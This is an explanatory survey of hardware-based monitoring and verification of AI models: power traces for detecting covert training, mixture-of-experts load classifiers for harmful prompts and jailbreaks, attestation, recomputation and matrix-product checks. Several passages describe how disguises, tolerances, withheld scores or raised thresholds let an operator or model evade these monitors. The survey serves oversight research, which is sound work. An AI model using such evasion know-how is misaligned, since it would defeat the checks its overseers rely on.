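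The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, but this method still caught 87% of the runs within a day. The false-alarm rate per run was about 0.1%. In a small-scale experiment, the disguise required 93% more computation to train a model equally well. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power traces, and the model of inference power has not been checked against real measurements. The detector also responds to anything with a rhythm similar to that of training, which may include some legitimate inference.

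Power is a much weaker guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values. Ten joules could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 0.5 trillion to 12.7 trillion operations.

Even if the verifier knows the format of the declared work, the worst-case bound on hidden computation is 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in that format. The bound exceeds full capacity because hidden operations may be faster than declared ones. It is deliberately cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the right conditions, the bound falls to as little as 0.059 times capacity.

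Rahman and Tajdari see the limited information in their readings as an advantage, because a company can submit to monitoring without revealing its weights, data or users' text. A fast current sensor may need more safeguards, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a network's architecture and weights. But neither kind of detector detects what a model says or intends, so both would register training whether the model was being trained to deceive its users or to be honest.

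## Whether physical signals track semantic error

A chip's current might still be indirectly linked to falsehood. If a model writes more when it is wrong, the extra tokens use extra energy, which a sensor on the power cable would register. This energy is measured in joules, unlike the "spilled energy" that researchers compute from logits. In some architectures, power and hardware counters also depend on the content of the text, which could offer a more direct clue.

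### Whether wrong answers are longer

Reasoning models often write more before a wrong answer than before a right one. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave five of them multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of commonly repeated falsehoods. All five used more tokens when they chose a wrong option, from 33.2% more for DeepSeek-R1 to 136.5% more for QwQ-32B.

The researchers also read 50 wrong answers from each of three models. In about half of them, the model reasoned at length without settling on an answer and then guessed. In about a third, it found the right answer early but kept reasoning and ended up with a different one.

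Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, saw the same pattern on six maths benchmarks. Answers that approached the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, partly because many were unfinished. Among finished answers, longer ones were also more likely to be wrong. The effect was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked examples.

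Length doesn't seem to cause the errors. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on medical questions and found that reasoning models typically wrote more when they got a question wrong. Two of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20b and 120b, have a setting for reasoning effort. Raising it made them write more and improved their scores on nearly every dataset, but their wrong answers were still longer than their right ones. Warner and colleagues conclude that harder questions probably lead to both more reasoning and more errors.

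If so, length mainly measures how hard a question is for the model. The model could then give a short wrong answer when it readily recalls a misconception. The TruthfulQA result eases this concern slightly, because its questions target misconceptions. However, the models saw the correct answer among the multiple-choice options, and they might reason less about an open question.

On very hard problems, the tendency for wrong answers to be longer can reverse. For *KAIO*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 331 Korean maths problems and kept the 44 that earlier leading models consistently failed. They then gave these to 17 newer models, three times each. Most showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers, but GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B wrote much more when they were right.

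| Test | Model | Tokens, right answers | Tokens, wrong answers | Difference for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | QwQ-32B | 453 | 1,356 | +199% |
| CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 503 | 1,227 | +144% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | QwQ-32B | 914 | 2,111 | +131% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 147 | 144 | −2% |
| KAIO (competition maths) | GPT-5 | 8,807 | 5,532 | −37% |
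| KAIO (competition maths) | Qwen3-32B | 10,931 | 6,570 | −40% |

The first four rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the last two from Son and colleagues. Perhaps the hardest problems need a long derivation, and a model that overlooks the difficulty finishes early. With 17 models and a 5% significance level, about one significant difference should appear by chance, but the results for GPT-5 (p = 0.0012) and Qwen3-32B (p = 0.0001) remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These p-values may be understated if the tests treated three attempts at the same problem as independent.

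For GPT-5, the standardised difference in length was 0.59. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a detector that used only length would have an AUROC of about 0.66, provided its user knew that longer answers were more likely to be right. A user who assumed the opposite, as most of the other studies suggest, would get 0.34. Length is therefore usable as a warning sign only after someone has graded a sample of the model's answers on the same task.

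Training can also remove the difference. Yang and colleagues developed the BARREL method to make reasoning models more accurate and more likely to admit ignorance. They trained models on examples that compare several candidate answers and then either confirm one or admit ignorance. A further round of training gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer.

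Before this training, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were 1.73 times as long as its right ones. Afterwards they were 1.04 times as long, and accuracy had risen from 42.0% to 50.5%. In two other models, the ratio fell from about 1.3 to 1.03 or 1.04. Developers who want models to be more accurate and give less rambling answers could therefore remove the signal without intending to evade a monitor.

### From length to energy

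Where length does predict error, energy will too, because longer answers take more energy. Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues (2025), in *Green Prompting*, sent 297,000 requests to three 7-billion-parameter models, one at a time on a single A100. Energy had a correlation of 0.9 with response length but only 0.08 to 0.19 with prompt length, as one would expect when a GPU reads a whole prompt at once but generates an answer token by token. The experimenters capped the answers' length and running time at several levels, which probably widened the range of lengths and made a strong correlation easier to get.

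They mention in their introduction that correctness doesn't significantly affect energy use. But they describe correctness as beyond the study's scope and didn't compare accuracy with energy use, so the remark isn't good evidence that power use and correctness are unrelated.

Some failures did show up in the energy readings. One of the models, Vicuna, sometimes repeated a single emoji until it reached the token limit, and these answers used unusually large amounts of energy. Counting the tokens would have revealed the same failure.

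A calculation shows how little energy adds to a token count. Suppose the correlation between error and length is 0.3, the correlation between length and energy is 0.9, and energy depends on error only through length. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between error and energy is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. To find out what energy adds, a researcher would calculate the partial correlation, which measures how error and energy are related among answers of the same length. Writing W for whether an answer is wrong, L for its length and E for its energy:

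r(W, E given L) = (r_WE − r_WL · r_LE) / √((1 − r_WL²)(1 − r_LE²))

The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.27 − 0.27 = 0, so energy doesn't help predict error once token count is controlled for. If the correlation between error and energy were 0.35 instead of 0.27, the partial correlation would be 0.19, and something other than length would have to explain it.

If half the answers were wrong and lengths were normally distributed, the token count in this example would have an AUROC of 0.67 and energy would have 0.65. Energy is only a noisier measure of the token count. It could help a verifier who has no access to the text or the token counts, but the model can change the energy reading by ending its answer sooner or later.

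Researchers also have to correct for length carefully. Yang and Armour (2026) found in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* that tokens late in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. A long output takes up more memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch, and the batch shrinks further as shorter requests finish.

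Suppose the first 1,000 tokens of an answer take 1 J each and the next 1,000 take 3 J each. A 1,000-token answer then takes 1,000 J and a 2,000-token answer takes 4,000 J. A correction that subtracts the same amount for every token would leave some of the long answer's energy unexplained. If long answers are wrong more often, this unexplained energy would predict error only because both increase with length. Comparing answers of exactly equal length avoids this problem.

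### Comparing models is not comparing answers

Yang and Armour measured energy and accuracy for whole models rather than individual answers. They ran 86 open models on seven benchmarks and six kinds of hardware. Many of the models could run with or without written reasoning, which gave 134 configurations. Each configuration processed many requests at once, and they recorded its average energy use over each benchmark.

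Across configurations, the rank correlation between energy and the number of tokens was 0.70 to 0.79. This is lower than the 0.9 that Adamska and colleagues found, mainly because some models use far more energy per token than others. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23. A verifier that used token count alone to predict which of two configurations used more energy would be wrong for 18 to 24% of pairs.

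High energy use did not guarantee good answers either. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used about 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, but scored lower (77.6 versus 79.5).

Even a perfect correlation between energy and accuracy across configurations would not show which answers to trust. Suppose a model uses 100 J for every answer without reasoning and is right 60% of the time, and uses 370 J for every answer with reasoning and is right 80% of the time. (Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 in Yang and Armour's tests.) The configuration that uses more energy is more accurate, but right and wrong answers within each configuration use the same energy, so energy measurements can't distinguish them.

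### Expert loads and harmful prompts

An ordinary model uses the same weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts at each layer and sends each token to the few that score highest. "Sydney" and "Canberra" may therefore go to different experts, so the GPU may do different work for two answers of the same length.

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful prompts without reading them. It uses each expert's load, the number of prompt tokens that the router sends to that expert. It gets the load from a profiling tool that records how many threads (parallel streams of instructions) the GPU launches for each expert. In a test on one model, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens.

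The system turns the loads into two kinds of features. Suppose a layer has four experts, each token goes to one of them, and a ten-token prompt gives loads of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The first kind of feature is each expert's share of the load, here 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The second kind describes the layer as a whole. Three of the four experts are active, so the coverage is 0.75. The effective number of experts is e^H, where H is the entropy of the shares, −Σ p·ln p. Here H is 0.90 and the effective number is 2.5, or 61% of the four, because one expert receives most of the tokens. Two further features compare this 61% with the coverage of 75%.

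The system then keeps the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several datasets, and fits a linear classifier to them.

Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of GPU. Each time, they trained the classifier on several sets of harmful prompts and tested it on a set it hadn't seen. AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999. In the hardest case, accuracy at the default threshold was 84.6%. If that test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the reported scores imply that the classifier caught about 86% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. A 16% false alarm rate is too high for a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

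The harmless prompts in these tests were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced. The two sets share the same sentence structure but differ in vocabulary as well as intent, though Lv and colleagues regard harmful intent as the only difference. Changing a word changes the tokens, which can change the experts they go to, so the classifier may be detecting dangerous words rather than dangerous requests. A tester could check this by including harmless questions that contain the same words, such as how to kill a stuck program. A comparison with a classifier that only counts how often each word appears would also help, but Lv and colleagues don't report one.

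The reading also has weaknesses as an independent check on answers. Lv and colleagues collect it while the model processes the prompt, before any answer exists, so it can't depend on whether the answer is true. It comes from profiling software that the provider runs. Lv and colleagues assume that the provider cooperates, but a dishonest provider could forge the reading. On a busy server, each expert may also process tokens from many users at once, so the counts would have to be separated by user.

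In principle, a verifier could also record expert loads during the answer. The loads would probably differ between "Sydney" and "Canberra", but they would also differ between two true answers, because the words are different. A classifier trained on such loads could learn that "Sydney" tends to be wrong in a particular set of questions without detecting whether an answer is true. It would fail on a question about Australia's largest city, where "Sydney" is correct.

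### When a signal follows the topic

A privacy test by Lv and colleagues shows how easily this kind of mistake can happen. They wrote medical prompts from synthetic clinical notes and tried to infer three things about each patient from the expert loads: whether the condition was recent or acute, whether it was severe, and whether it was related to cancer. They tested the classifiers first on a random split of the prompts and then on types of scenario missing from the training data.

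| Property | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Recent or acute | 0.710 | 0.429 |
| High severity | 0.765 | 0.448 |
| Related to cancer | 0.725 | 0.746 |

All three classifiers seemed to work on the random split, but two of them did worse than guessing on unseen scenarios. A rule that used only the scenario did about as well as those two on the random split, so they had probably learned which scenarios usually involve severe or acute illness. The loads did carry some information about cancer, perhaps because it has a distinctive vocabulary.

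A test of truthfulness could make the same error. If a model makes more mistakes about medieval history than about football, a classifier could appear to detect falsehood when it is only recognising the topic. It would predict errors on that mix of questions, but it would also rate a true statement about medieval history as suspicious. Testing the classifier on whole topics left out of its training, rather than on randomly held-out questions, exposes this.

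In the same experiment, Lv and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the prompts from the loads. It recovered none of the exact names, dates or clinical values, and its output overlapped only slightly with the original wording. This doesn't prove that the loads are safe to share, since a better attack might recover more. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, *MoEcho*, that inferred attributes of prompts from expert loads and reconstructed generated text from the sequence of experts. That sequence preserves the order of the tokens, which is lost when loads are totalled over a whole prompt.

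### Unusual inputs and ordinary mistakes

RouteScan also detected jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Lv and colleagues trained the classifier on plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks from one tool, then tested it on jailbreaks from two other tools. The AUROC was between 0.954 and 1.000, but accuracy at the default threshold fell to 84.7% in one case.

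These scores are hard to interpret because the harmless prompts in the test were not disguised. A jailbreak tool adds a lot of unusual text, and the classifier could score well by recognising that text regardless of the request inside it. Applying the same disguises to harmless requests would show whether the classifier is responding to the request or to the added text.

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small changes calculated to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Those changes can also cause unusual activity in the network, which a monitor might detect from electromagnetic emissions or hardware counters. Detection is fairly easy when the classifier has ten labels, because the monitor can learn what normal activity looks like for each one and raise an alarm when the activity doesn't match the label the classifier gives.

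This approach probably wouldn't work for false statements by a language model. Most of a model's factual errors are responses to ordinary questions, so the input may not be unusual. A language model can also give too many different answers for a monitor to learn the normal activity for each one. And a model that repeats a common misconception may compute its answer in much the same way as a true one, as the experiments on associated errors suggested. The monitor would then have no abnormal activity to detect.

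### Private facts in the power reading

Fu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that power draw can reflect the meaning of what a model processes. They studied models that compress part of a conversation's history into a recurrent state, a block of numbers that doesn't grow with the conversation. Attention instead stores separate vectors for every past token. Several recent large models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, use both. A private fact that a user mentions can change the recurrent state and continue to affect the computation long after the conversation has moved on.

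The model's internal state can affect power use in two ways. The chip does arithmetic on the state's values, and the power this takes depends on those values. In a mixture-of-experts model, the state also influences the router, so the same public words can go to different experts depending on what the user said earlier.

Fu and colleagues recovered private facts from a conversation using power readings from a small test board that repeated a fixed sequence of operations. They also used an account with no special privileges on an A100 divided among several users, and inferred a user's age from the whole GPU's power draw while the model processed public text. In a separate experiment, they isolated the recurrent state to confirm that it contributed to the signal.

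The public text was the same for every user, so neither its length nor its words could have revealed their ages. The result therefore shows more than a link between energy and the number of tokens. It also shows that a power sensor on a commercial GPU can detect a difference in activations, at least under favourable conditions.

Those conditions were demanding, however. The GPU experiment needed repeated requests and calibration within the same session, and the observer had to know the model and have labelled examples from other people. All the conversations were synthetic or written for the experiment. Fu and colleagues counted an inference as successful if it beat a baseline that used only the training labels. That standard is sensible for a privacy leak, but a reliable check on a model would need a much higher one.

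A person's age also differs from the truth of an answer because age can affect the content of a whole conversation, so the recurrent state may contain many traces of it. Whether "Canberra" is true depends on how one word relates to one question. Probes on activations suggest that the model may represent that relation somewhere, but it could be a much smaller part of the computation.

Findings like these may also make physical readings harder to obtain. Fu and colleagues report that NVIDIA recommended disabling telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing after an earlier study identified users' models from power and temperature. Linux restricted access to processor power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys. A signal detailed enough to show that an answer is false will probably also reveal private information, which gives operators good reason to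 withhold it from outsiders.

### A direct test of power and truth

None of these studies compares the power a chip draws for true and false answers of the same length. An experiment could make this comparison with one GPU, an open model and a current sensor on the supply cable. The model should answer one request at a time, so that other users' work doesn't affect the reading.

The main difficulty is separating truth from the words. One solution is to choose pairs of questions whose answers can be swapped:

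| Answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "What is the largest city in Australia?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | True | False |
| "Sydney" | False | True |

The experimenter supplies each answer and records the current while the model processes it. Each set combines two questions with two answers, so that every question and every answer appears once in a true combination and once in a false one. Within a set, a signal that depends only on the question, only on the answer, or on the sum of the two effects would have an AUROC of 0.5. Both answers must have the same number of tokens, which rules out answer length as an explanation.

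Supplied answers aren't the model's own mistakes, and a model may process them differently. The experimenter should therefore also ask the same question many times and keep cases where the model gives both true and false answers of equal length. This holds constant the prompt and the model's familiarity with the subject. However, it leaves out questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer, and those may be the errors other detectors miss. Swapped answers can cover some of them.

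Any effect is likely to be small, so the experiment would need to repeat each measurement. Suppose the average difference between true and false answers is a tenth of the random variation from one run to the next. A single measurement of each answer would give an AUROC of only about 0.53. Averaging 400 runs of each answer would make the random variation 20 times smaller and raise the AUROC to 0.92. This works only if the rest of the variation is random. Averaging can't remove the physical signature of a question's words, and repeating the question makes that signature clearer.

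The experimenter should randomize the order of the runs, because a GPU that warms up during the experiment would otherwise make later answers look different. Fixing the clock speed would remove another source of variation. The experimenter should also include some answers that are one token longer than the rest. If the sensor can't detect this known difference, its failure to detect falsehood is only weak evidence that true and false answers produce the same physical signals.

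The detector must train on some topics and take its test on others. Its AUROC should then be compared with those of several simpler methods on the same answers:

- the token count, which should score 0.5 because the lengths are equal;
- a classifier that reads only the text;
- the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the confidence it states when asked;
- a probe on the activations, placed at the answer tokens.

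Comparing a power detector with more than one baseline matters because any of them can be weak in a particular setting. In the *BARREL* experiments, a probe for wrong answers had an AUROC of only 0.529, while the model's stated confidence had one of 0.718. A power detector that beat only that probe wouldn't be very impressive.

The number of answers determines how small an effect the test can rule out. If a detector does no better than chance on 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, the 95% margin of error on its AUROC is about ±0.025. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 6,400 of each. These figures assume that the answers are independent. Answers to questions on the same topic usually aren't, so a real test would need more.

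Running the test on both an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model would make sense. A clear negative result would be unsurprising in the ordinary model, where only the activation values differ between the two answers. In the mixture-of-experts model, the detector may well succeed on familiar topics by recognising which experts handle which words. If its accuracy disappeared on new topics, the detector would be using the current to identify the text, not to tell whether the text is true.

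If the detector still worked on new topics, the experimenter would have to run the same computation on a second GPU to rule out hardware faults, which can change both the answer and the power. The experimenter would then count how many false answers the power detector caught that the activation probe had missed.

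## Proving which computation ran and who measured it

Hardware can support the claim that a particular model produced an answer and that the chip did the arithmetic correctly, although physical readings are poor evidence that the answer is true. A verifier can either rely on a statement signed by the chip or repeat some of the work and compare the results.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what a machine loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment and on hashes. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and shields from everything else, including the operator's own system software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string, so a hash can identify a set of weights without revealing them.

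Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a company and an auditor who don't trust each other could test a model this way:

1. The protected environment starts from a published software image and generates a public key and a matching secret key.
2. The chip hashes its firmware and the image. It signs these hashes and the public key with a signing key that nobody can extract from the chip.
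3. The company and the auditor compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected, and check the signature against the chip vendor's public key.
4. The company encrypts its weights so that only the protected environment can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
5. The environment decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test, and publishes a second attestation that ties the hashes of the weights, code and questions to the result.

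Users of a live service can then ask for similar evidence. The environment runs only if the hash of the weights matches the published one, and each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

A machine could load the right program but return an answer from somewhere else, and attesting only to what it loaded would not detect this. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee called proof of execution. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, and the hardware signs its evidence only after the program has run to completion on the given input. The evidence covers the output, and the challenge prevents the operator from replaying an old result.

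Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on protected CPU cores, producing 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Running the model on the same number of unprotected CPU cores cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, so using CPUs instead of a GPU made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the protection roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but the GPUs available to them could not extend that protection across several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. In these systems, a verifier checks signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU.

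Attestation requires trust in the chip vendor. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware and ties the verifier to specific GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust. However, a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the weights.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

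A verifier with a copy of the weights can rerun a prompt and check whether the answer matches. But honest reruns often differ, because computers round after every operation and the order of operations affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

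*TOPLOC* (2025) compares activations instead, because rounding changes them only slightly. The operator records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier processes the finished text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and checks that its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones. The paper reports that this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false positives.

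However, Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect smaller changes such as quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. A classifier they fitted to the same recorded values detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the problem seems to be the threshold rather than the data. A more basic limitation is that matching activations show only how the model responds when it reads the text, and they would match just as well if a person had written the text.

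Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. To sample a token, most software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so their choices should differ only because of rounding.

Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 5.0 and "Sydney" 4.2, and the random numbers added to them are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the model should answer "Canberra". If the operator reports "Sydney", the reported token falls short of the highest total by 0.2. A shortfall of 0.001 could easily be a rounding error, but repeated shortfalls of 0.2 suggest that the operator ran something else.

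When operators were honest, more than 98% of their tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens, even at false-positive rates below 1%. Storing the model's attention data at lower precision was a subtler change and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on different GPU types varied so much that the standard score could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The score could reliably detect this change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator.

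The verifier can check a random sample of outputs instead of all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that the project did not control. The project used TOPLOC to check the work done on them, and according to the paper, checking random batches gives contributors a reason to be honest on every batch. If a verifier checks 1% of outputs at random, an operator who falsifies 500 of them has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of going undetected. An operator who falsifies only one has a 99% chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a swapped model than a single altered answer.

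Recomputation requires the weights, the full prompt and, for Token-DiFR, the random seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights or the seed. In principle, the operator could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a model takes to read the text. It also proves an integer approximation of the model, not the floating-point version that the service runs. The two versions can give different results on long texts, and an honest operator then can't produce a proof.

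### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes much less work than recomputing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the checking method in 1977.

Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], and suppose the operator claims that their product is C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]. The last entry should be 8. Instead of recomputing the product, the verifier picks a vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. With r = (1, 1), Br is (2, 3), so A(Br) is (8, 18), but Cr is (8, 19), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10) and the test misses the error, because the zero cancels the column that contains it.

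If the verifier sets each entry of r to 0 or 1 at random, it catches this error half the time and any other error at least half the time. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, some row of D has a non-zero entry, say in column j. For any choice of the other entries of r, switching entry j from 0 to 1 changes that row's result in Dr, so at most one of the two values can give zero. With k independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2^k, or 1 in 256 for eight vectors.

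Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while checking the product with one vector takes 3n². For n = 8,192, checking with eight vectors takes about 1/341 as many multiplications as computing the product.

The guarantee no longer holds if the operator knows r before it commits to C, because it could then choose an error that r doesn't reveal. The verifier should therefore draw r only after receiving C.

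Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tested such a check that June on several of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and on an H200 from the older Hopper generation. To allow for rounding, they measured the relative gap between A(Br) and Cr for correct products and set the tolerance at three times the largest gap. For 16-bit numbers, the tolerance was about 0.0006. Flipping a single bit in one correct product raised its gap from 0.0003 to 0.0020, and the check rejected it. The H200 reproduced all 20 of the largest gaps recorded on one Blackwell GPU to within the allowed margin.

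The tolerance allows some cheating. On the H200, an operator who didn't know the vectors could hide an error of about 0.1% of the output with 16-bit numbers and 0.5% with 8-bit numbers. An operator who did know them could pass off a product that was wrong by half its size. Alpay and Başaran fixed this by deriving the vectors from a hash of the claimed product, so that any change to the product also changes the vectors. The gap for the same false product rose to 0.64, and the check rejected it. Comparing several GPUs was less effective. When four of them returned the same false product, the comparison didn't detect it.

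Alpay and Başaran also ran one Blackwell GPU at full load for 14 minutes, while its power swung rapidly and its temperature reached 80°C. None of the 139,264 products they checked was wrong. If the checks were independent, the true error rate under those conditions is probably below 1 in 46,000. But they tested only one healthy GPU, and they cite studies of large fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error.

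### When a fault causes the falsehood

These methods can catch false content only when the computation departs from its specification. A software bug can cause this. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A hardware error in the computation can have similar effects.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults by flipping random bits in the weights of small models. They then gave the models competition maths problems or coding tasks. The kind of failure depended on the bit-error rate, which is the share of bits that flip. At low rates, the answers were fluent but the reasoning was wrong. At intermediate rates, the models also began to mix languages or stop early. At high rates, they mostly produced malformed tokens.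 The change was abrupt in the coding tasks, where faulty logic dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and every corrupted output above that rate consisted of malformed tokens.

To put these rates in context, the second column below gives the expected number of flips in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

| Bit-error rate | Expected flips | Hardware with rates in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | Data-centre memory with error correction |
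| 10⁻⁹ | 112 | On-chip memory at normal voltage |
| 10⁻⁷ | 11,200 | On-chip memory at reduced voltage |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 million | Hardware exposed to radiation |

The failures at low bit-flip rates are the most worrying, because a reader could mistake them for ordinary reasoning, but they are also the least certain result. At a rate of 10⁻¹², about nine in ten copies of such a model would contain no flipped bits, and small models get many competition problems wrong anyway. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they separated errors caused by flips from ordinary mistakes.

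Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual instructions while an A100 ran six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, one random flip crashed the program or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. That is close to the 85.9% expected if each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of causing either failure (1 − 0.783⁸). With more flips, the most common failure became a crash, which is visible, unlike a changed answer.

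Chai and colleagues examined 200 runs in which the output changed without a crash. They traced 89% of these to wrong numbers and the rest to wrong memory addresses. The wrong numbers were often enormous. In one case, flipping one bit turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the most significant bit of a number's exponent silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for the low-order bits.

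A check that tolerates rounding should still catch the faults most likely to change an answer, because those are large, and the small faults it misses are mostly harmless. However, a matrix check covers only matrix products. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that these take 42.8 to 96.6% of running time in language-model workloads, so other operations need their own checks.

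The verifier also needs a trustworthy copy of the inputs. If a bit flips in a stored weight, as in Wen and colleagues' simulation, the GPU may still multiply the damaged weights correctly. A check that reads the same memory would then find nothing wrong, and a hash taken at loading would miss a later flip. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) explains that a fault while the model reads the prompt mainly damages its stored record of the conversation. Checking only the arithmetic that produces the answer could miss that damage too.

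None of these checks detects an ordinary falsehood. Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney because of what it learned in training. The attestation lists the approved weights, a rerun gives "Sydney" again, and every matrix product is correct. But the checks rule out a hardware fault or a swapped model, so an investigator knows to look at the model or its input.

### Signing a probe's score

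Attestation could also protect a check that does respond to meaning, such as a probe, which an auditor could supply because Schnabl and colleagues' design accepts any test code. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, shows how to identify secret weights when the code of the server that loads them is open source. The verifier inspects this code, and the server hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation.

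The two designs could be combined to produce a certified probe reading for each answer:

1. The auditor fits a probe to the model and publishes a hash of its weights, layer and threshold.
2. The server loads the model and the probe and hashes both.
3. As the model writes an answer, the server copies the activations at the chosen layer and computes the probe's score.
4. The protected hardware signs the score, the hashes of the model, probe, prompt and answer, and a serial number.
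5. The verifier checks each signature and looks for missing serial numbers.

The operator could no longer edit a score or substitute a weaker probe without changing a hash. Without the serial numbers, it could withhold the worst scores. It could also send some requests to an unprotected machine, so users would have to reject answers without an attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tested ordinary benchmarks, not probes, so the overhead of this arrangement is unknown. The probe must also match the exact version of the model in use. Their compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The design can certify that a compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike or that the same threshold works for both.

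Physical attacks limit all of these methods, because an operator who breaks the secure hardware in its own building could obtain valid signatures for false readings. Signing a probe's scores also doesn't make them more accurate, so a deception probe that barely beats chance on trained lies would still barely beat chance.

### Who holds the weights, sensors and thresholds

Someone still has to choose the probe, set its threshold and respond to its alarms. An operator that makes all of these decisions can weaken a check without altering any readings. For example, raising a detector's threshold makes it miss more false answers. An attestation could prove which threshold the operator used, but not that the threshold was sensible.

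| What someone controls | What the operator can do if it has sole control |
|---|---|
| Weights | Prevent outsiders from rerunning outputs or fitting their own probes |
| Sensors and logs | Withhold or replace readings, unless the verifier installs its own sensor |
| Thresholds and test cases | Make alarms rare, or train the model to pass the tests |
| Publication | Suppress or delay an unfavourable finding |

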